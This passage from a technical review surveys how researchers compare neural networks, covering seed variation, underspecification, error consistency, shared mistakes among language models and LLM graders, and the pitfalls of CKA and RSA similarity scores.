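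To test whether real data have several sufficient features, Allen-Zhu and Li used the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network as input to new networks. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions. When new ResNet-28-2 networks received only an eighth of the channels, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but the accuracy of their ensemble fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. With networks twice as wide, the ensemble lost less than half a percentage point. Artificial data drawn from bell curves lack the multi-view structure, and ensembles gave little or no benefit on them, even though the networks again started from different weights.

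These experiments support the claim that image data contain many redundant features. They are weaker evidence that each network learns one feature of a class and ignores the rest. Networks that combine headlights and wheels in different proportions would also make somewhat different errors, and averaging would improve their accuracy too. Allen-Zhu and Li also present heat maps in which ten networks seem to recognise cars by different parts, but only for a handful of photographs.

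### Networks that differ only in their random seeds

If chance influences which features a network learns, networks trained with different random seeds should behave differently when features that usually occur together no longer do. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, 100 times. Each time, they trained the same pre-trained model further to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

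On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set in which common shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentences where this shortcut fails, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, and on those that only swap subject and object, from 0% to 66%. The copies must have used word order to very different degrees.

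The copies still had much in common. All of them scored at least 93% where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer, but they averaged 28% where it fails, below the 50% expected from guessing. No copy scored above 4% on passive sentences, where word overlap wrongly suggests that "the student was stopped by the doctor" implies "the student stopped the doctor". The copies were also fairly consistent on the other five of the six main categories in HANS. They all seem to have learned the easy feature, word overlap, and to have differed mainly in how much they also used a harder one.

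Later work suggests that the difference is more than one of degree. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax and the others as using something close to a "bag of words", which ignores word order. It cites a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues that found the two groups in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Training would not easily move a network from one basin to the other.

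D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that perform about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where the wrong feature predicts the label in the training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, so the marks predict the diagnosis in the training images. Every network trained on these images would probably learn the same shortcut and fail in the same way without the marks. Underspecification instead leads to networks that fail in different ways.

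D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks to classify the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The networks probably relied to different degrees on whatever detail pixelation removes.

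On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two of the networks disagreed on 50.9% of images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet photographs of the same classes. This comparison is harder to interpret, because the networks were right on only about a quarter of ObjectNet, and two networks can both be wrong and still disagree. But their accuracies varied more than chance would explain on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), and not on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.203).

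The same pattern appeared in a medical system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions with different seeds and tested them on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test set. For two of the versions, they also compared the predicted probabilities with how often patients had the disease. The two versions' results were nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for the new one.

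### Networks trained by different methods

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) used 82 image models to study larger changes than a new random seed. They compared each model with the same ResNet-50 and counted the ImageNet photographs that exactly one of the two classified correctly. The main comparison included only models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in quality would not explain the results.

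| Second model | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Images that only one model classifies correctly | Accuracy of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 78.9% |
| CLIP-S | Training objective and data | 16.9% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Training objective and data, with no training on ImageNet labels | 23.0% | 83.4% |

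CLIP-S and ALIGN learned from images paired with text from the web. CLIP-S did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on nature photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested whether the models' features also differed by training a linear classifier on half of the numbers in the ResNet-50's representation and half of those in another model's. It was more accurate than a classifier trained on either model's full representation, and the gain was largest when the other model was CLIP-S. They conclude that the models' features overlap but that neither set contains the other. The classifier is a kind of probe, so its accuracy does not show how much of the information in a representation the model itself uses.

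The 23.0% for ALIGN probably overstates the effect of training on its features. A zero-shot model chooses a label by comparing the image with the name of each class, so it never learns how ImageNet's labels are applied. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained a classifier on ALIGN's representation, its accuracy rose to 84.7% and the share of images that only one model classified correctly fell to 16.8%. Part of the original difference must have come from how ALIGN chose its labels.

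None of these results identifies a specific feature that one network uses and another does not. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for finding such features without guessing them in advance. It compares training methods rather than individual networks, averaging over many networks trained with each method, so differences between seeds mostly cancel out.

The method starts by measuring how much each training image affects the prediction for each test image. Shah and colleagues train thousands of networks on random parts of the training set and fit a simple formula to the results:

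output for test image x ≈ sum of θᵢ over the training images i that the network saw

The number θᵢ estimates how much training image i raises or lowers the output for x. If two training methods lead networks to use different features, the networks should depend on different training images. For example, networks that recognise a cat by its fur would depend on training images with similar fur, while networks that use its shape would depend on images of cats in similar poses. Shah and colleagues scale each method's vector of θ values to the same length and remove from one vector the part that points in the same direction as the other. They then look for patterns in what is left and collect the test images that best fit each pattern. A person inspects these images, suggests a feature they share, and adds it to other images to test whether it affects networks trained with one method more than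 those trained with the other.

In one comparison, Shah and colleagues examined networks trained with and without data augmentation, in which developers randomly crop and flip the training images. The method picked out photographs of spiders on webs. When the researchers laid a faint web pattern over random images, confidence that the image showed a spider rose by more than ten percentage points in networks trained with augmentation, but by only about one point in networks trained without it. Adding yellow polka dots raised confidence in "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without.

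In a task that required telling landbirds from waterbirds, adding a small yellow patch made networks trained from scratch 12 points more confident in "landbird" but slightly lowered the confidence of networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Adding a human face raised the confidence of the pre-trained networks by up to 4 points and had no significant effect on networks trained from scratch. The effects of features also varied with the step size and the number of images per training step. A pattern of rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points at one setting and 2 at another.

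These are interventions, so they are good evidence that the networks use the features to different degrees. But the methods also produced networks of different accuracy, such as 89% with augmentation and 81% without, so the features might have mattered only on images where the networks' answers differed. To check this, Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the test images where both kinds of network usually gave the same answer. For five of the six features, the similarity between the new pattern and the original was at least 0.97 out of 1. For the human face, it was 0.74. Networks can therefore differ in how they reach their answers even on images where the answers match.

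### Whether scale brings networks together

Most of the networks above are small by current standards, and larger ones might converge. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger image model pre-trained on about 300 million images. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 16.0% for the ResNet-50 networks. On ObjectNet, the BiT pairs disagreed on 25.3% of images. However, all the BiT copies started from the same pre-trained weights and were more accurate than the ResNet-50 networks, so the lower disagreement cannot be attributed to size alone.

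Larger models sometimes vary more between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Excluding the variation that comes from using a limited test set, the estimated standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Fine-tuning large BERT models on small datasets is known to be unstable, so this difference is probably not a general effect of size.

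A more systematic study used an existing collection of language models, each trained from scratch with its own random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. For two models p and q, they measured the difference between these probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models match exactly:

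KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)), summed over all tokens s

At the start of training, the models gave almost the same predictions because they all treated every token as about equally likely. They became more similar between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, their predictions diverged sharply, even though all the models were getting better at predicting text. After that they slowly converged again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had begun.

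Convergence also depended on the kind of word. Predictions for frequent words and for function words such as "the" became similar across seeds. For rare words, the models differed more at the end of training than at the beginning, plausibly because they had fewer examples to learn from and chance had more influence. The study measured only predictions, and 410 million parameters is far fewer than today's leading models have.

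*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models with different seeds by mapping how strongly their components respond to different patterns in text. The maps had very similar overall structure, with some differences that the study did not explain. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model using sparse autoencoders, which describe each of a network's activations using a few items from a large dictionary. It found similar features in many cases. Both studies support convergence, but they compared models that had a lot in common. The four small models shared a training setup, and the two Gemma models belong to one family and divide text into tokens in the same way.

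Two recent papers test the broadest claim of convergence, the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. It corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs then disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that larger-scale relationships between inputs also converge, if researchers compare which inputs are related rather than the exact distances between them. It found much weaker convergence in the distances.

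Networks that agree on which inputs are related may not use the same features. A network that recognises cats by their ears and one that recognises them by their tails would both place most photographs of cats near other photographs of cats. Moreau, Vassilev and Chen (2021) give a real example in *When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features*. They trained networks to recognise how a person was travelling, such as on foot or by train, from a phone's sensors. One network received only acceleration and another only the strength of the magnetic field, so they shared no input features. The directions in which their final representations were most correlated still corresponded to the networks' scores for each mode of travel. The representations were similar because both networks had learned to predict the same labels.

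## What agreement between outputs measures

Researchers can compare the answers of two networks without looking inside either of them, so this kind of comparison works even for commercial models whose weights are secret. The simplest score for two networks f and g is output agreement:

agreement = (number of inputs x with f(x) = g(x)) / N

where N is the number of inputs. High accuracy forces this score up. If the networks are right on fractions a and b of the inputs, they must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least a + b − 1 of them. Two networks with 90% accuracy agree on at least 80% of inputs, and two with 99% accuracy on at least 98%, whatever features they use.

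*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example in which owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could then separate pets from wild animals by detecting traces of the camera, and it would mostly agree with a network that recognised the animals themselves.

Klabunde and colleagues describe a correction for accuracy that divides the rate at which two networks disagree by the error rate of one of them. If the networks disagree on 5% of inputs, the score is 1 when that network is wrong on 5% of inputs and 0.1 when it is wrong on 50%.

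### Comparing probabilities

Agreement depends only on each network's top answer, so it can understate or overstate how similar the networks' outputs are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) for the same two options disagree, although their outputs are nearly identical. Models with probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) agree, although one gives the first option almost all the probability and the other gives it barely more than half.

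The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full probabilities. It measures how far each network's probabilities, p and q, are from their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

Fehlauer and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Unlike KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and with logarithms to base 2 it ranges from 0 to 1. It is about 0.0003 for the pair that disagrees and 0.27 for the pair that agrees. Researchers average this divergence over a dataset to compare two networks.

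The divergence between two networks' output probabilities gives more information about their outputs than agreement does, but not much more about their features. Doubling the scores in a network's last layer, before they become probabilities, makes the network more confident without changing its answers or the features it uses, but the divergence between the original and altered networks is above zero. Two accurate, confident networks have low divergence and high agreement because both are usually right.

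### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For each input, it records only whether each network is right or wrong. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. If the networks' errors were independent, the expected overlap would be

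c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare the judgements of two people:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two networks are each right on 90% of inputs. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 82%. If the observed overlap is 91%, then κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The networks are then both wrong on 5.5% of inputs instead of 1%, so each shares more than half of its errors with the other. A κ of 1 means they are right on exactly the same inputs, and a negative κ means they tend to fail on different ones. The two networks described earlier that read independent features, each with 95% accuracy, have a κ of 0.

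Geirhos and colleagues consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. They give the analogy of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same output by different steps.

The measure, κ, was applied to people and to 16 standard image classifiers, using pictures such as line drawings, silhouettes and images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The classifiers' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest score, 0.793, although they differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331, compared with 0.068 for a ResNet-50 and a person. These images separate features that normally occur together, so consistent errors on them are better evidence of shared features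 than consistent errors on ordinary photographs are.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei trace part of the effect to how Geirhos and colleagues obtained the networks' answers. The networks had learned 1,000 narrow classes, and Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of related classes to get 16 broad ones. Qian and colleagues found that this made the networks heavily favour some categories on line drawings. Networks that overuse the same category are right and wrong on many of the same images, even if they have little else in common. The very high scores between networks fell when a newly fitted classifier replaced the averages.

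A gap in accuracy also limits κ. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and networks 54%, so κ could not exceed 0.56 even if the networks failed on every image that people got wrong.

### Easy and hard inputs

The formula for c_exp assumes that all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose 80% of inputs are so easy that every network gets them right, and that on the other 20% each network is right half the time, independently of the others. Each network is still 90% accurate, but any two of them are both right on 85% of inputs and both wrong on 5%, which gives a κ of 0.44. The errors are independent at each level of difficulty, so the consistency comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard inputs.

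More generally, let d be the probability that a network gets a particular input right, and let p be the average of d over the dataset. For two networks with the same d and independent errors on each input,

κ = Var(d) / (p(1 − p))

where Var(d) is the variance of d across inputs. If every input is either certain to succeed or certain to fail, κ is 1.

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) found in *Trivial or Impossible* that ImageNet is fairly close to this extreme. They trained variants of ResNet-18 that differed in one or more respects, such as starting weights, data order, training method or architecture. Error consistency with the original network was about 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture affected it about as much as allowing small random variations in the graphics card's arithmetic.

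Across 13 of these networks, all were right on 48.2% of the test images and all were wrong on 14.3%. Their average accuracy was 69%, so if the images had been equally difficult and the errors independent, all 13 would have been right on only about 0.8% of images and all wrong on almost none. The pattern also held for 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network, an adversarially trained network and a CLIP model. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. On the remaining 42.5%, at least two models were right and at least two were wrong.

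Meding and colleagues then removed the images that were trivial or impossible for the networks and recalculated κ on the rest. For many pairs it fell close to zero, which they interpret as evidence that some networks make independent decisions. This probably goes too far, because they removed images on which the networks agreed, which itself lowers κ. With only two networks, the same procedure would leave only disagreements. With 11 or 13, it still lowers κ, but by less. The result does show that most of the original consistency came from images on which almost any network would have succeeded or failed.

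The reason those images are trivial or impossible is less clear. An image may be hard for any network, whatever features it uses, because the object is tiny or hidden. Or it may be hard only for networks that rely on a particular feature, in which case their shared failure is evidence that they share that feature. People who saw one trivial and one impossible image could tell which was which 81% of the time, and networks were less accurate on images with several kinds of object or an unusual presentation. Much of the difficulty is therefore visible to people, and wrong labels explained only a small part of it.

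### Shared mistakes in language models

Error consistency treats all wrong answers as equal, so if one network mistakes a cat for a dog and another mistakes it for a toaster, they count as consistent. Recent work on language models looks at which wrong answer each model gives.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

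| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, every pair of models agreed on their errors more often than chance. This agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared origins. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

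Goel and colleagues proposed a measure called CAPA, which adapts κ in two ways. It counts two models as agreeing only if they choose the same option, and it can use their full probabilities. If each question has k options and only the chosen answers are known, the expected agreement is

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

and the rest of the formula is the same as for κ. Take the two networks with 90% accuracy and an error consistency of 0.5, and suppose there are four options. CAPA is 0.52 if they always choose the same wrong answer and 0.22 if they never do. The version with full probabilities replaces the observed agreement with the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. This has an odd consequence: two identical models that give all four options equal probability score 0, the same as two independent models.

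Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Here too, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The two studies are only partly independent, because both used this leaderboard. The models in both are well behind the best of late 2026, so neither study shows whether the trend has continued.

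These shared errors are a practical problem when one model grades another, because the grader accepts mistakes that it would make itself. In one test by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

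### How much a shared mistake proves

Shared errors should in principle be much better evidence of shared features than shared correct answers. Consider two image classifiers with ten possible labels and 90% accuracy. The probability that both label a given image correctly is 0.9 if they are identical and 0.81 if their errors are independent, so a shared correct answer is only 1.1 times as likely for identical networks. The probability that both give the same wrong answer is 0.1 if they are identical and about 0.001 if their errors are independent, so a shared wrong answer is 90 times as likely for identical networks.

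This advantage shrinks quickly if networks with different features have other reasons to make the same mistake. The simplest such reason is a wrong label. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, that both networks give the true answer in those cases, and that their other errors are independent. Their accuracy according to the labels is still 90%, but κ is now 0.47, and identical networks are only twice as likely as these to give the same "wrong" answer. On ImageNet, where Meding and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6% wrong labels, the wrong labels matter little for networks with 69% accuracy, because these networks make so many real errors. For more accurate models, wrong labels can make up a larger share of the remaining errors. This could explain some of the increase in shared errors among better language models.

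Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may tend to prefer a wrong option because it is close to correct, and that some questions are harder than others. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend. This result does not rule out tempting options as an explanation, because easy questions can have them too.

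Language models also learn from much of the same text. If that text repeats a false statement, two models may both learn it and give the same wrong answer. The models would then be similar in what they had memorised, but we could infer little from this about which properties of other questions they respond to.

A shared mistake is most informative when researchers have designed the input so that one particular feature leads to it. For example, McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies all failed on sentences built to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, which points to that shortcut much more clearly than a shared mistake on an ordinary exam question would.

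### Choosing inputs that separate two networks

Instead of correcting for easy inputs, researchers can look for inputs on which two networks give different answers. Golan and colleagues call these controversial stimuli and generate them automatically. To find an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they maximise

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to the presence of a 7. Taking the minimum means that the score is high only if all four conditions hold. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that reached at least 0.75.

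To find which networks classify images most like people do, researchers generated images on which two networks disagree, so that a person's answer must count against at least one of them. They did this for every pair of nine digit classifiers and asked 30 people to rate how likely each digit was to be present. Over the whole set of images, the model that matched people best was one that learns what each digit looks like and picks the digit that could best have produced the image. On ordinary test digits, however, standard classifiers matched people better than this model did.

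An experiment with 60 people and seven classifiers of small photographs gave similar results. Two of the classifiers had the same architecture, but one had also learned to model which images are likely to occur, and it predicted people's judgements significantly better over the whole set of images. In both experiments, other people's judgements predicted a person's judgements better than any model did.

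A controversial image proves that two networks compute different functions, but it does not identify the features behind the difference. When both networks were standard classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people. Such images may depend on differences that never affect the output for realistic inputs, such as the weights a network gives to pixels that are always black in those inputs. Failing to find a controversial image does not prove that the networks compute the same function, because the search can get stuck. Golan and colleagues used only one trained copy of each model, so some of the disagreement may have come from the random seed rather than the model's design.

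Controversial images are more useful for comparing features when their content is recognisable. For example, a photograph of an animal taken with a type of camera not usually used for that animal would distinguish a network that detects the camera type from one that detects the animal. Researchers can search existing photographs for such cases as well as generating images from noise.

### Comparing how strongly each image favours a class

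An answer also hides how close the decision was. Two networks may both call every picture in a set a cat, while the pictures that one finds most cat-like are the ones that the other nearly calls dogs. Decision variable correlation, the measure that Qian and colleagues developed for comparing networks and brains, is meant to detect this. It works on two classes at a time:

1. For each network, take the representations of the images in the layer before the output, and compress each one to 25 numbers.
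2. Find the direction that best separates the two classes. An image's position along it is its decision variable, such as how far it leans towards "cat" and away from "dog".
3. Correlate the two networks' decision variables across the images of one class, then average the results over all classes and pairs of classes.

Comparing images within one class removes the similarity that arises only because both networks can tell cats from dogs. Qian and colleagues also correct for noise by splitting each network's neurons into two halves and dividing the correlation between networks by the correlation between halves of the same network.

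They applied the measure to 43 networks trained on ImageNet and to recordings from the visual areas of two monkeys, using 3,200 computer-generated pictures of eight kinds of object. The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, and the networks were about as similar to one another. The correlation between a network and a monkey averaged only 0.29. Nine robust networks averaged 0.69 among themselves, although robust networks can agree less in their answers even as their representations become more alike.

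Decision variable correlation is finer-grained than error consistency, and a shared preference for one category does not inflate it. But it uses a newly fitted direction instead of the network's own output, so, like a probe, it can pick up information that the network does not use. Simple properties of the pictures also contribute to the correlation. Raw pixels alone had correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys.

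The measure also doesn't separate features that occur together within a class. Networks A and B from the earlier worked example use different input variables, and at r = 0.9 their error consistency is about −0.08. But the correlation between their decision variables is about 0.75, because x₁ and x₂ still rise and fall together among examples with the same label.

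## Why comparisons of representations overstate similarity

Decision variable correlation keeps only one direction of each representation, whereas most comparisons use every neuron in a layer. Neurons can't be matched by position, because two networks may have different numbers of them and the 17th neuron of one has no particular relation to the 17th neuron of the other. CKA and RSA therefore first compare inputs within each network. If one network represents two photographs almost identically, the scores depend on whether the other network does too. This allows comparisons between any two networks, or between a network and a brain, but it discards the information about which properties made the photographs alike.

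### How the scores work

Let X and Y be the two networks' activation tables for the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing them with CKA. The usual version, linear CKA, takes three steps:

1. Subtract each neuron's average activation from its column, so that every column has a mean of 0.
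2. For each network, make a table of similarities between inputs. The similarity of inputs i and j is the dot product of their rows, which means multiplying each neuron's two activations and adding up the results. This gives K = XXᵀ for the first network and L = YYᵀ for the second.
3. Multiply the matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by the overall size of the two tables:

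CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number can be calculated from neurons instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. The top line adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. CKA is therefore a summary of correlations between neurons, the kind of evidence that *Zoom In* considered too weak to establish that two networks have the same features.

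RSA uses distances instead of dot products. For each network, a researcher calculates the distance dᵢⱼ between the representations of every pair of inputs, and then correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = correlation between dᵢⱼ in the first network and dᵢⱼ in the second, over all pairs i < j

The researcher chooses the type of distance and the type of correlation, so RSA is a family of scores.

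Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole representation changes neither dot products nor distances, so it has no effect on linear CKA or on RSA with ordinary distances. Stretching the representation along some directions does affect both scores. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because a score unaffected by any stretching would be the same for every representation with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also wanted the score to reflect their finding that the representations of networks with different starting weights tend to vary most along similar directions.

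### Two networks that share no feature

The two-number example from earlier shows how high CKA can be without any shared feature. If network A has a single hidden unit with activation x₁ and network B has one with activation x₂, each activation table has only one column. With a correlation of r between x₁ and x₂, the formula becomes

CKA = (Σ x₁x₂)² / (Σ x₁² · Σ x₂²) = r²

The score is 0.81 at r = 0.9 and 0.98 at r = 0.99. At r = 0.9, RSA gives 0.81 with squared distances and about 0.78 with ordinary distances. Replacing x₂ at random, as before, lowers both scores to about 0, although neither network has changed.

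CKA also ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative. This is reasonable for a measure of representations, because the next layer can reverse a unit's sign with a negative weight. But at r = −0.9, two networks score 0.81 even though they give the same answer on only 14% of inputs.

Networks that blend the two features score even higher. If one network's hidden unit computes 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and the other's computes 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, CKA is 0.97 at r = 0.9 but 0.52 after the random replacement. The second score reflects how differently the networks weight the features, which is barely visible in the first.

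### Similarity between examples

Scores can also be high when the features in the data are independent. Photographs resemble one another to different degrees before any network processes them. Two pictures with blue sky in the upper half have similar pixels, so the early layers of most networks will represent them similarly.

This happens even in untrained networks. Suppose each neuron in a first layer computes a weighted sum of the input with random weights. With enough neurons, the dot product of two representations is close to a fixed multiple of the dot product of the two inputs. Wide random layers therefore all have nearly the same similarity table as the inputs, and so as each other. In the two-number example with r = 0, the CKA between networks A and B is 0, but the CKA between two random layers of 100 neurons is about 0.97.

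Hermann and Lampinen also found that image classifiers trained to identify one property, such as shape, were more similar by representational similarity analysis (RSA) to untrained networks than to networks trained to identify another property.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied this problem and proposed a correction in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding large random noise to all the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using different noise for each. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should have much more in common. The small number of images may have raised both scores, since CKA tends to be too high when there are fewer inputs than neurons.

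The correction removes whatever part of each network's table the inputs themselves can explain. Let K⁰ be the table of similarities between the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues fit each network's table K as a multiple of K⁰ and keep the remainder:

K′ = K − α·K⁰, where α = Σ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

They then calculate CKA from the two remainders, after removing their negative eigenvalues to make them valid similarity tables. For RSA they do the same with tables of distances. In the example above, the corrected CKA was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the original network and its fine-tuned copy.

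Cui and colleagues ran a larger test of how well each score distinguishes trained networks from random ones. They compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the weights or shuffling the weights.

| Block of layers | CKA, against noisy networks | Corrected CKA, against noisy networks | CKA, against shuffled networks | Corrected CKA, against shuffled networks |
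|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In the last three of the eight blocks, neither score identified more than 2% of the pairs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really differ because the two datasets contain different classes. Another possible reason is that deep layers transform the input too much for a multiple of K⁰ to capture the input's influence.

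The correction also helped when they fine-tuned a language model on text in four languages. Fine-tuning on a language less like English should change the representations more. The rank correlation between expected and measured similarity was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version. The gain was much smaller when they used similarity to predict which networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted images. The average rank correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145, so even corrected similarity only weakly predicts how differently two networks will behave on unusual inputs.

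This correction does not generally remove the effect of co-occurring features. It does in the two-number example, because the input contains only x₁ and x₂. The input table is then the sum of the two networks' tables, and removing it lowers CKA from 0.81 to 0. But suppose the input also contains 1,000 other independent numbers with the same variance, which neither network uses. These numbers determine most of the similarity between inputs, so α falls to about 0.002 and the corrected score is still about 0.81. A photograph is more like this second input. A cat's ears and tail cover few of the photograph's pixels, so two photographs of cats can have quite different pixels even though both contain ears and tails.

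### Co-occurring features

In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested how far co-occurring features can raise RSA scores. In their terms, a "mimic effect" is a high score between systems that process their inputs very differently, and a "modulation effect" is a change in the score when the same two systems receive different test inputs.

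A simple demonstration uses two mathematical functions instead of trained networks. In one, the similarity of two inputs depends on the distance between them, and in the other, on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The same two functions were applied to two sets of points. In the first set, which was arranged in two clusters, inputs that were far apart also lay at wide angles, and the functions' similarity tables were highly correlated. In the second set, distance and angle were unrelated, and the correlation was low.

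Dujmović and colleagues then trained VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One network learned from ordinary images. For the others, they changed a single pixel in every image, at one of ten positions that depended on the image's class. These networks learned to use only the position of the pixel. They classified test images perfectly when the pixel was there and performed close to chance when it was missing. The ordinary network ignored the pixel and was equally accurate with and without it.

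The networks that used the pixel differed in where the ten positions were. For one network, the researchers measured how far apart the ordinary network placed the ten classes in its last convolutional layer, and chose positions with a similar pattern of distances. If the ordinary network represented cats and dogs similarly, for example, their pixels would be close together. For the other two networks, the distances between positions were either unrelated to those in the ordinary network or negatively correlated with them.

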